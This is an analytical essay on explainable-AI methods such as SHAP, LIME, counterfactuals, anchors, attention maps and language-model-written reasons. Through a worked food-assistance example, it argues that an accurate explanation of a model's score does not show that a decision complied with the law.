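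A SHAP value explains a score relative to a baseline. The usual baseline is the average score, which, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, may not be the score of any possible case. Nobody in the example scores 0.5. A presumably wants to know why the agency refused her and paid someone else, so the second or third row is more relevant to her than the first. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues for this reason that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference group, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes using cases with a different outcome as the baseline.

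The law has not settled which comparison to use, even where it has addressed the question. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote official guidance that suggests two ways of finding them. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. For A, the first comparison would list her claims and address, and the second only her claims.

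When inputs are related, the result also depends on how v(S) is calculated. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the score one would expect after learning the inputs in S, which includes whatever those inputs reveal about the others. They then suggest treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation manageable. In the example so far, the two approaches agree. Suppose instead that half of applicants have incomes like A's and half like B's, and that 80% of the first half and 20% of the second have two or more earlier claims. Learning A's income now raises her expected score from 0.5 to 0.62, because it makes earlier claims more likely. The approach that accounts for this link gives A's income +0.06 and her claims +0.14, and gives B's income −0.06 and his claims +0.26.

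So two people get different charts from identical calculations, and both charts credit an input that the model ignores. This also happens with real data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. The index still received high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Such a chart may interest a doctor, but it is misleading for someone asking what the model did with her file.

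The number of sets S doubles with every extra input, so a tool with 137 inputs, like COMPAS, would have about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ of them. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets, which adds another source of variation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that two runs with different random seeds can produce different lists of important factors for the same person.

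With all those settings made explicit, A's original chart means the following:

> The model scored this applicant 0.3 above the average for all applicants. Treating the inputs as independent, the Shapley formula attributes 0.2 of that difference to her earlier claims, 0.1 to her short stay and none to her income.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a counterfactual explanation a fixed form: the variables had certain values and the score was p; had they had certain other values, with everything else constant, the score would have been p′. To find the new values, a program looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

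λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, y′ is the target score, and d measures how far apart the real and altered files are. The program raises λ until the altered file's score is close enough to the target.

There are so few inputs that we can try the changes on A's file. With fewer than two earlier claims, she scores 0.4 and gets the benefit. With a longer stay at her address, she scores 0.6 and is still denied. Changing her income has no effect. Changing both the claims and the length of stay lowers her score to 0.2, but changing the claims alone is enough. The counterfactual for both A and B is therefore fewer earlier claims.

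A cannot undo claims she has already made. If the agency limits the search to things she could change, the best available score is 0.6 and there is no counterfactual to report. Including claims is still useful if the record might be wrong, since it shows her which entry to check. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search limited to easily changed features can hide that a decision depended mainly on something fixed, such as race. It could also lead people to believe that they could have controlled the outcome.

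When several changes would reverse the decision, the distance measure determines which one the program reports. Suppose the agency raised its threshold to 0.65, and that A has made exactly two earlier claims and has lived at her address for four months. Either one fewer claim or eight more months at the address would now get her the benefit. If the program compares the raw numbers, it reports the claim, because one is smaller than eight. If the file records her stay in years, the eight months become 0.67, which is smaller than one, so the program reports the address instead, even though A's circumstances and the model are the same.

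The usual remedy is to divide each difference by how much that input varies in the data, often measured by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. This removes the effect of units but makes the result depend on the dataset. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

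*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tests several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. The program searched for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With unscaled distances, it cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With distances scaled by the median absolute deviation, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34. For other students, the unscaled version produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4.

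The same experiment revealed that the network was using race. For every Black student in the examples, the final counterfactual included being white. A counterfactual that mentions race is therefore good evidence that race affected the result. But the paper stresses that race may still have influenced the decision if the counterfactual doesn't mention it, because a counterfactual lists only one of the ways the result could have been different. With many inputs, there are many such ways. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A practical search may also miss the closest counterfactual. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual strong only if no closer case gets a different decision, and weak otherwise.

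As advice, a counterfactual needs further assumptions. It holds everything else constant, which people often cannot do. Barocas and colleagues give the case of a borrower who takes a better-paid job on a lender's advice, and in doing so resets his length of employment, which the lender also counts. The lender may also retrain its model before he applies again. One proposal they discuss is to treat the explanation as a promise and honour it whatever the current model says. Without such a promise, A can rely on no more than this:

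> If the file had shown fewer than two earlier claims but had otherwise been the same, the model in use that day would have given a score of 0.4, and the claim would have been paid.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method because readers of a LIME explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to. An anchor's precision is the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The user sets a minimum precision (95% in the paper), and the program looks for a rule that meets it with as much coverage as possible.

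The search starts with an empty rule, which has a precision of 50% for A because the model denies half of all applicants. The program then tries adding single conditions:

| Rule | Precision for a denial | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year at the address | 50% | 50% |
| Two or more earlier claims | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 25% |

A rule about income would also have a precision of 50%. "Two or more earlier claims" meets the minimum, so the search stops there. Adding the address would give another true rule, but it would cover half as many people. In practice the program estimates precision from samples, so it can guarantee the minimum only with high probability. Calculating coverage can also take a lot of computation. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software therefore looks for the shortest rule instead, because short rules tend to cover more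 cases.

Precision depends on where the sample cases come from. Suppose 97% of recent movers also had two or more earlier claims. Günther and colleagues define precision over the people who satisfy the rule, so "under a year at the address" would have 97% precision and count as an anchor, even though the address never affects a decision. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues instead fix the rule's conditions and fill in the rest of the row from other records. This would break the link between moving and claiming, and precision would drop back to 50%.

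Short anchors can be revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One anchor they found combined being male, Black and unmarried with having one to five prior offences and a crime that was not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. Cases close to the decision boundary may need much longer anchors.

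An anchor also states its own limits, which the other methods don't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation as a simple model together with the region where it is supposed to hold. An anchor fits this description exactly, and LIME fits it approximately. SHAP does not fit, because its values come with no clear region. For A, the anchor can be put in one line:

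> In at least 95% of sampled cases with two or more earlier claims, the model's result is a denial.

### Attention maps and saliency maps

Attention is a step inside many neural networks, including the ones behind language models. Suppose the agency replaces its formula with a small network that takes as input three passages of A's file, on her claims, her address and her income. The network computes a relevance number s for each passage and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax formula, weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), so the weights are positive and add up to 1. It also represents the content of each passage as one or more numbers, called the passage's value. The attention step multiplies each passage's value by its weight and outputs the sum. An attention map displays the weights but not the values.

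This omission can reverse the apparent result. Let the network always give claims a weight of 0.2, the address 0.1 and income 0.7. The claims passage has a value of 2 if it reports two or more claims, the address passage has a value of 2 if it reports a stay of under a year, and both are otherwise 0. The income passage always has a value of 0. If the network adds 0.2 at the end, A's score is

0.2 + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.8

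This network gives every applicant the same score as the original formula, yet its attention map shows 70% of the weight on income. The map accurately shows one step in the calculation, but anyone who read it as a list of reasons for the score would be misled. A large language model performs this step many times in each of many layers, so whoever draws the map must also decide which layers to show or how to average them.

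All that A could conclude from her map is this:

> At this step, the network gave the passage about income 70% of the weight when it combined the three passages.

A saliency map marks the parts of an image or text to which the output is most sensitive. The basic version calculates the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. Programs can usually calculate it for a neural network in one pass, but they need access to the network's weights, which LIME does not. With the original formula and A's stay at her address recorded in months, the gradient for the address is zero, because a slightly longer stay would still be under a year. The map would leave the address blank even though it added 0.2 to her score. If the two conditions are instead numbers that can vary between 0 and 1, the gradients are 0.4 for claims, 0.2 for the address and 0 for income.

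Integrated gradients, a common variant, avoids some blanks by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For A, a baseline that meets neither condition gives 0.4 and 0.2, while a baseline of 0.5 for each condition gives 0.2 and 0.1, the same as SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that many gradient programs use a baseline of all zeros, typically a black image for a photograph. A black pixel then gets no credit, however much the network relied on it, because it already matches the baseline.

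For the basic kind of map, each pixel's brightness translates into a narrow claim:

> If this pixel changed very slightly and the rest of the image stayed the same, the score would change at about this rate.

### Reasons written by a language model

An agency can also have a language model write the reasons in ordinary sentences. A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next, given everything before it. If the agency gives it A's file and the word "denied" and asks for an explanation, the text depends on those inputs and the patterns the language model learned in training. They do not include the scoring formula, so the language model has no information about the formula beyond its result.

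Letters refusing food assistance often mention income, so B's might well do so too, for example by telling him that his income of $2,300 exceeds the limit of $2,082. That statement is true and refers to the right rule, but income had no part in B's score. The same statement would be false in A's letter.

If the agency also supplies the SHAP values, the letter can present them in readable prose. The explanation will still depend on the reference group the agency chose, and the rewording may omit that group or add a reason that isn't in the SHAP values. For example, "Your earlier claims were the main factor" sounds complete even if "compared with all applicants" has been left out.

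When the language model decides the case itself, its stated reasons can influence the decision only if it writes them first, because they then become part of the text from which it computes the decision. Even then, the decision may depend on parts of the file that the reasons leave out. Finding out takes an experiment, such as editing the reasons and checking whether the decision changes. Many systems also pick each next word partly at random, so a second request can produce a different letter.

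Reading the letter alone, A is entitled to believe only this:

> Given this file, this result and this instruction, the language model produced this text.

### Who makes the choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude from a survey of 105 works that every way of dividing a prediction among its inputs relies on assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which baseline to compare the case with, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered cases count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through a network. They recommend reporting these choices along with the results, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

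The organisation that made the decision usually also makes the choices. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives it a new form of power over the people it is supposed to inform, because it decides which few factors they hear about. Bordt and colleagues argue that when a person wants to contest a decision, the organisation has an interest in an explanation that is hard to challenge, and can find one without falsifying anything by trying reasonable settings until it gets a convenient result. The agency in the example could remove A's earlier claims from her chart by changing the reference group from all applicants to denied applicants.

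An agency could reduce this freedom by publishing its settings before it decides any cases and using them for everyone. Applicants would then know that nobody had picked the settings to suit their file. But published settings can still be poor. A would also need to know which reference group the agency used to understand why her chart gives earlier claims +0.2, when a comparison with the people the agency paid would give +0.4.

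## Why a description of a decision does not show that it met the rules

Suppose the agency now publishes its settings, uses the same ones for everyone, and sends applicants explanations that match the model's calculation exactly. (Real explanations often don't match it exactly, which is a separate problem.) Applicant A, who earns $1,900 a month, receives a complete and accurate account of why the model scored her at 0.8, but she still can't tell from it whether the agency was entitled to refuse her.

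### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. An explanation describes how a model's output depends on its inputs. The method computes it from the model, the applicant's file and the method's own settings.
2. Whether a decision complies with a rule depends on the decision, the true facts and the rule.
3. Two cases can share an explanation and still differ in the facts or the rule.
4. An explanation, however accurate, therefore does not establish that a decision complied.

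The two applicants illustrate step 3. Only an income above $2,082 a month makes an applicant ineligible, so the agency broke the rule by refusing A. B earns $2,300, so the rule required the agency to refuse him. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search gave the same results for both applicants, even though the agency was wrong to refuse A, so those results can't prove that it was right to refuse B.

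The rule can also change while the facts stay the same. If the legislature had cut the limit to $1,800 the day before, the agency would have been right to refuse A, even though her file, the model and her chart would all have been identical.

Step 2 is a simplification, and a fuller version widens the gap between describing a decision and showing that it met the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists the background principles that make government action lawful: legality, reasoned decision-making, transparency, participation and review. If the agency had a duty to hear A before refusing her and didn't, the model's inputs don't record that failure, so an explanation of the model can't reveal it.

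When people on lower incomes tended to have more earlier claims, the version of SHAP that accounts for links between inputs did distinguish the applicants, giving A's income +0.06 and B's −0.06. But both values have the wrong sign, because a positive value means that an input contributed to refusal. A's income makes her eligible, and B's makes him ineligible.

If the agency printed each applicant's recorded income beside the chart, a reader could find the mistake in A's case by comparing that income with the limit. But this comparison uses only the file and the rule, so she could have made it without the chart.

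*Record Sufficiency* uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument to show what is missing. To justify refusing B, the agency would make a claim (he is ineligible), offer data for it (his payslips), and cite a warrant that connects the two (the income limit). It would back the warrant with the regulation that sets the limit, and allow for exceptions, such as income that doesn't count. B's chart contains none of this. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* similarly describes a justification as facts and legal provisions joined by a chain of argument. Sunny accordingly tests a county's stated reasons against an encoded version of the statute.

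### What a zero for income shows

Explanations can still expose a breach. Income has a value of zero in both applicants' charts, and either chart should alarm an auditor who knows that the rule depends on income. The zero is evidence that the model did not apply the required test. It doesn't show that the agency wrongly refused a particular person, because B's chart has the same zero.

The zero could also have an innocent cause. An employee may have checked everyone's income before the applications reached the model. Or LIME may have missed a limit that the model does apply, because none of its altered copies of the file moved the income across $2,082.

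A large value for income wouldn't prove compliance either. Suppose the model refused everyone who earned more than $1,800. A's chart would attribute her refusal entirely to income, but the agency would still have used the wrong limit.

Explanations are most powerful when a forbidden factor is among the inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) considers a job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white. That may be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Showing that the employer followed the rules is much harder. In the paper's example, changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both gets her the interview. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that the employer must ignore, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. A single explanation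 that reveals no breach therefore leaves most of the possible breaches unchecked.

### Four harder cases

The food assistance model is easy to criticize because it does not use the only fact that matters. Some of the same problems would remain with a better model.

An explanation can accurately describe a decision that rests on a wrong fact. Suppose the agency replaces its model with a one-line program that refuses anyone with a recorded income above $2,082. The calculation now matches the rule exactly, and anyone can follow it. Then an employer reports a $290 payment twice, so A's file shows $2,190. The program refuses her although she is eligible, and the explanation correctly gives her recorded income as the cause.

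The explanation helps A because she knows what she earns, but she is lucky that it mentions the faulty entry. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She will notice the error only if the counterfactual she receives happens to be about that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could show her the whole record and ask her to check it.

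A lawful factor can stand in for a forbidden one. In the original model with the threshold at 0.65, the agency refuses only people who have both moved in the past year and made two or more earlier claims. Suppose 80% of foreign applicants and 20% of citizens have moved in that time, and half of the people in each group, whether or not they have moved, have the earlier claims. The agency then refuses 40% of foreign applicants and 10% of citizens. Nationality is not an input, so it can't appear in any chart, and a refused citizen gets the same chart as a refused foreigner. An outcome audit would find the difference by counting refusals in each group. A court would then have to decide whether the agency was justified in using recent moves as a factor.

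An agency can reach the right outcome on the wrong ground. B is ineligible because his income is too high, but the model refused him because of his earlier claims and his recent move. A tribunal that rehears the whole case will look at his payslips and refuse him again. An American court following *Chenery* looks at the ground the agency gave, so if the letter cited his earlier claims, the court would normally send the case back. The agency could then refuse him because of his income, and B may gain only time. The court's approach matters more to people like A, whose incomes are low enough but whom the agency refuses on the same ground.

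The chart is relevant to the legal question here because, if no official took part, it is some of the best evidence of the basis for the agency's decision. It shows that this basis was bad, so the agency still has to supply a good one from another source.

Some rules set a standard that takes judgment to apply. Suppose claimants lose a week's benefit if they miss an appointment without a reasonable excuse, and a mother misses hers because her child is in hospital. A model trained on past cases scores her excuse as weak, and an accurate explanation shows that two previous absences lowered the score. Someone still has to decide whether having a child in hospital is a reasonable excuse, and be ready to defend the answer.

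In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of a judge who must decide whether the "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. She might ask whether wetlands connect to rivers, whether boats have used them, and what the drafters intended. Two judges could reach opposite answers, each with a respectable defense. Measuring how strongly each consideration affected one judge's conclusion wouldn't show which judge had the better argument.

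### When the aim is unclear

Even a vague standard appears in the text of the law, but the aim of a policy may not be written down anywhere. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that politicians often leave aims unstated because the policy is a compromise between people who want different things. Ministers can set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the scheme exists to save jobs or to get the money back. A developer who automates the scheme has to make that decision in order to tell the program what to maximise.

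Coyle's main case is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. It gave most weight to matching each school's results from previous years, which held back the best pupils at schools that usually did poorly. It left out small classes, so many pupils at private schools escaped the downgrading. Its purpose was to prevent grade inflation, which Coyle says the government had not stated publicly beforehand. After a few days of protest, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

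An accurate explanation of one of those grades might have been short: the teachers ranked this pupil third in her class, and the third-ranked pupil at her school usually gets a B. She could have understood it completely and still had no answer to her complaint that nobody should grade her by strangers' results. The government had never settled how far preventing grade inflation should outweigh fairness to individuals.

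Some scholars welcome automation because it forces governments to state their objectives. Coyle doubts that this will resolve the underlying conflicts, since compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". Her point applies less to cases like A's, because legislators who disagree about what food assistance is for can still agree on an income limit, and a court can enforce the limit without knowing the purpose. It applies more when the law lets an agency choose whom to inspect or whom to help first, because there may be no exact rule to compare the model's choices with.

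### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify what they do

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. Babic and colleagues describe John, who gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for an infection. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

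A model has no motives, but its calculation plays a similar role. The earlier claims and the recent move explain both refusals. There was no normative reason to refuse A, but B's income was a normative reason to refuse him, even though the model never used it.

Babic and colleagues argue that the law usually calls for normative reasons from its own officials. When an American appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision, it examines the reasons in her opinion, not whether she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues also imagine a transparent system for allocating donor organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but cuts by a tenth the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients would trust the system less once they understood it.

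Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise hold that justifiability serves fairness, trust and contestability better than transparency does. This conclusion is slightly too strong for public bodies, because Babic and colleagues mean an ethical justification, based on how a system distributes benefits and harms. An agency whose decisions are fair overall still needs a legal ground for refusing a particular applicant. Motives can also matter in law. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know that a judge had taken a bribe. Similarly, a tribunal hearing a discrimination claim may need to know whether race influenced the result, and an explanation of the model is relevant evidence.

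### Whether this asks more of machines than of people

Officials also give reasons after they have decided, and these may not be the reasons they acted on. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. This may be because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, according to research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reported by Young (2022).

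In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out and rejects the objection, which has two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

Both premises could be true without affecting the argument about A and B. If a caseworker refused A while a perfect brain scanner recorded her every thought, the recording might show that she was tired and disliked people who claim repeatedly. That would explain the refusal completely, but the agency would still have to show that A earned more than $2,082. The same test applies when the agency uses a model. If it could defend a refusal by describing the model's calculation, it would be held to a lower standard than the caseworker, who has to cite the rule.

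The standard for human explanations is also quite modest. Vaassen (2022) points out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that a hiring committee gives reasons like "Candidate A's references are unconvincing", not a report on its members' neurons. The candidate can dispute whether the reason is true and whether it should matter for the job.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a double standard, specifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. One reason to support this is that a fault in a model can affect every applicant in the country, while a caseworker's prejudice affects only the cases she handles.

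Another way to relax the demand is to justify the tool rather than each decision. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) argues that the state may owe citizens reasons for permitting a medical AI system, which testing and official approval can supply, without owing them an account of how it works. That seems reasonable for a tool that reads scans, but it doesn't help the agency with A, because permission to use a model is not a legal ground for refusing an eligible person.

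*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) makes the fullest case for explanations. Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but notes that others can still judge the reasons they give. He also observes that if someone accepts all the facts but disputes the reasoning, seeing the data and the system's accuracy rate won't help her. This is most true when applying the rule takes judgment. A mother who missed an appointment because of a hospital visit has to know how the agency weighed that visit before she can dispute its decision. Someone refused under an exact income limit needs only the limit and her payslip to do so.

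Buijsman concludes that the decision needs explaining, and that this need not involve explaining the AI. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with high scores and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Everyone whose claim fails can then get an explanation from the person who rejected it. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances works similarly, since the employee never sees the score.

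### What evidence should overturn a decision

If A wants her refusal reversed, she has to persuade someone that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision maker by its own standards. Their main example is a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay and accepts a certain risk of error. They distinguish four levels of fault, with the most serious first:

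| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the truth, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what the person's true details warrant, given the risk the bank accepts | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
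| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for her or someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels are grounds for reversing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods reach only the bottom two, even if the explanation is accurate and the person's intuitions about lending are right.

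They trained a decision tree on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers and looked for rejected applicants who were very close to approval. One had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but nothing in the counterfactual shows which. The bank could respond by rejecting both. (The tree was a deliberately poor one. It was right 68% of the time, and since 70% of the borrowers were good risks, approving everyone would have done slightly better.)

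When a model refuses one applicant and approves a similar one, the refusal can be the correct decision. Suppose a bank should approve everyone whose true chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but its model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26, when the bank should refuse both. The person at 0.2 has found a real error, but correcting it would not get her approved.

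LIME has the same problem. Near x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls as x rises, with a slope of −2, and LIME reports this slope exactly. The true chance of repayment rises with x, so the model must be inaccurate. Yet it correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a LIME weight with the wrong sign always means the model is inaccurate to some degree if two conditions hold. The altered copies must vary each input independently, and LIME's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of that input's contribution to LIME's formula. If an accurate model's output would rise with the input, a weight with the wrong sign makes LIME's line fall. A curve that never falls can get no closer to a falling line than a flat line does, so LIME's error for an accurate model would be at least as large as that variance.

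The paper does not treat anchors carefully enough. In its example, the anchor covers everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, all of whom the model approves, but a sound rule requires the bank to refuse anyone below 0.5. The conflict therefore concerns people between 0.25 and 0.5. The person in question is at 0.55, so the rule doesn't cover her. If it did, approving her would itself be wrong, and there would be no need to look at similar cases.

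Legal rules often do apply to the person. A's income is within the limit, so the rule makes her eligible and the refusal is wrong. But the rule, her income and the agency's refusal are enough to prove this without the anchor about earlier claims.

### Three kinds of evidence beyond explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

Disagreement among equally good models is one of three reasons to look again at a decision. If developers repeat the same training process with a different random seed, they get another model that performs about as well. Suppose an agency trains 100 of them, and 30 approve an applicant whom the other 70 refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from this process has about a 30% chance or more of being wrong in her case. This is a good reason to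 look again, but it is the weakest of the three, because the 70 may be right. Agreement is weak evidence too, since 100 models that all ignored income could all wrongly refuse the same applicant.

An applicant can also challenge a decision because it was based on wrong data. If she proves that her true details differ from those on file, and the model gives a different result for the true ones, the agency must either reverse the decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of altered inputs, which is called "what-if" access. Correcting the record would have helped A when her employer's mistake inflated her income. It wouldn't help her against the original model, which had the right income but didn't use it.

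The last is evidence that the model did not consider. For example, a student whose professor accuses her of cheating can produce her drafts and notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model given more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than the best possible model given less. But an actual model may fall short of that ideal, and there may be no model that covers the new evidence, so the person has to argue herself that it matters.

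A's case is simpler than any of these. A bank has to predict whether someone will repay, but A's income and the limit already settle whether she is eligible, so her payslip proves a fault of the most serious kind. A fraud score is more like the bank's prediction because it estimates something hidden. But the framework holds decision makers to standards they chose, and while a bank may choose to turn away some good customers to avoid bad ones, a benefits agency may not refuse people whom the law entitles to payment.

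The paper also argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence. That remains an argument rather than settled law.

### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote require less than Freiesleben and colleagues. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision, and they adopt the first. The German applicant's counterfactual may well meet that standard. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree more about how much a person must show than about what counterfactuals show.

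Huang and Grote are still pessimistic about counterfactuals used alone. They discuss Kyle Behm, who was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after doing badly in personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, but reports from previous jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. It was valuable for him to learn that a better test score would have got him an interview. Another applicant whose illness had affected his work could receive the same counterfactual and be unable to use it. Similarly, A and B both learn that the agency would have paid them if they had made fewer claims, but only A can then show that she was eligible anyway.

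Knowing which explanation to ask for can take expertise. In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are usually linked to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can rebut the prediction if he knows all this and learns that his diet was the deciding factor in it.

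Their remedy is to let people put several what-if questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. A could ask what would happen if she earned nothing, and then if she earned $5,000. The score would be 0.8 both times, which, together with the income rule, should easily be enough to get a review. The number of questions has to be limited because an outsider with many answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers also cost money. The proposal covers only fully automated decisions. Where an official makes the final decision, a person would also need to know how the official interpreted the model's output.

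*Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that the chief obstacle was access to evidence in 75% of them and not knowing why the decision was made in only 7%. An applicant who is told she has "insufficient credit history" has a reason, but she can't check the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar people. The study probably understates the problem of secrecy, because it covers only disputes that reached litigation, and people who never learn why an agency refused them are less likely to sue.

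## How closely an explanation matches the model

The food assistance model is short enough for its explanations to be exact. Explanations of larger models rarely are, because they have to be much shorter than the model to be useful, and shortening an explanation usually lowers its fidelity.

### Fidelity and simplicity

Fidelity is easiest to define when the explanation is itself a small model, as a LIME formula is. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) calls the original model f and the explanation g, and measures the distance d(f(x), g(x)) between their outputs for an input x, here an applicant's file. Smaller distances mean higher fidelity. The expected error is the average distance over the people who apply, and the worst-case error is the largest distance for any possible applicant.

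The food assistance model gives people with two or more earlier claims a score of 0.8 or 0.6, depending on how long they have lived at their address, and gives everyone else 0.4 or 0.2. A simpler explanation ignores time at the address and gives 0.7 to people with two or more earlier claims and 0.3 to everyone else. Its score is off by 0.1 for every applicant, but it gets every denial right because the model denies exactly the people with two or more earlier claims. An agency that advertises the fidelity of its explanations should say whether they match the model's scores or its decisions.

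In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model. Rao turns this into a theorem about a model f and its explanation g. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest computer program that computes f, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and define K(g) in the same way. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one x. If g and f gave the same output for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

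The one-condition explanation of the denials is consistent with the theorem, which rules out exact short explanations only for models whose behaviour is complicated, however their code is written. The agency's program adds up three numbers, but its behaviour is simple, because checking a single condition gives the same decisions.

The input on which f and g differ could describe an applicant who will never exist, such as someone with 400 earlier claims. The theorem also does not show that an explanation of a single decision is wrong. It concerns explanations meant to cover every input, whereas a local explanation has to match the model only near one person's file. Rao shows that, judged by worst-case error, the best simple explanation of a neighbourhood is at least as accurate as the best simple explanation of the whole model. For example, the statement that the agency denies everyone with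 two or more earlier claims could be exactly true even if a large neural network handled all the other applicants.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people can follow. No general procedure can calculate it, and a program of a few lines can scramble its input so thoroughly that no reader could predict the output.

Rao concludes that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The proof shows only that the error can't be zero. The lower bound on the error depends on how far apart two outputs can be, and doesn't grow with the complexity of the model. For a yes-or-no decision, one mismatch among all possible applicants makes the worst-case error 1, even if the average error is tiny. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand a low average error. Rao recommends stating such a tolerance explicitly,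 which none of the laws described earlier does.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation method that agrees with the model 90% of the time. If an agency used it to explain 100,000 decisions by letter, about 10,000 of the explanations would be wrong, and no recipient could tell from the letter whether theirs was one of them.

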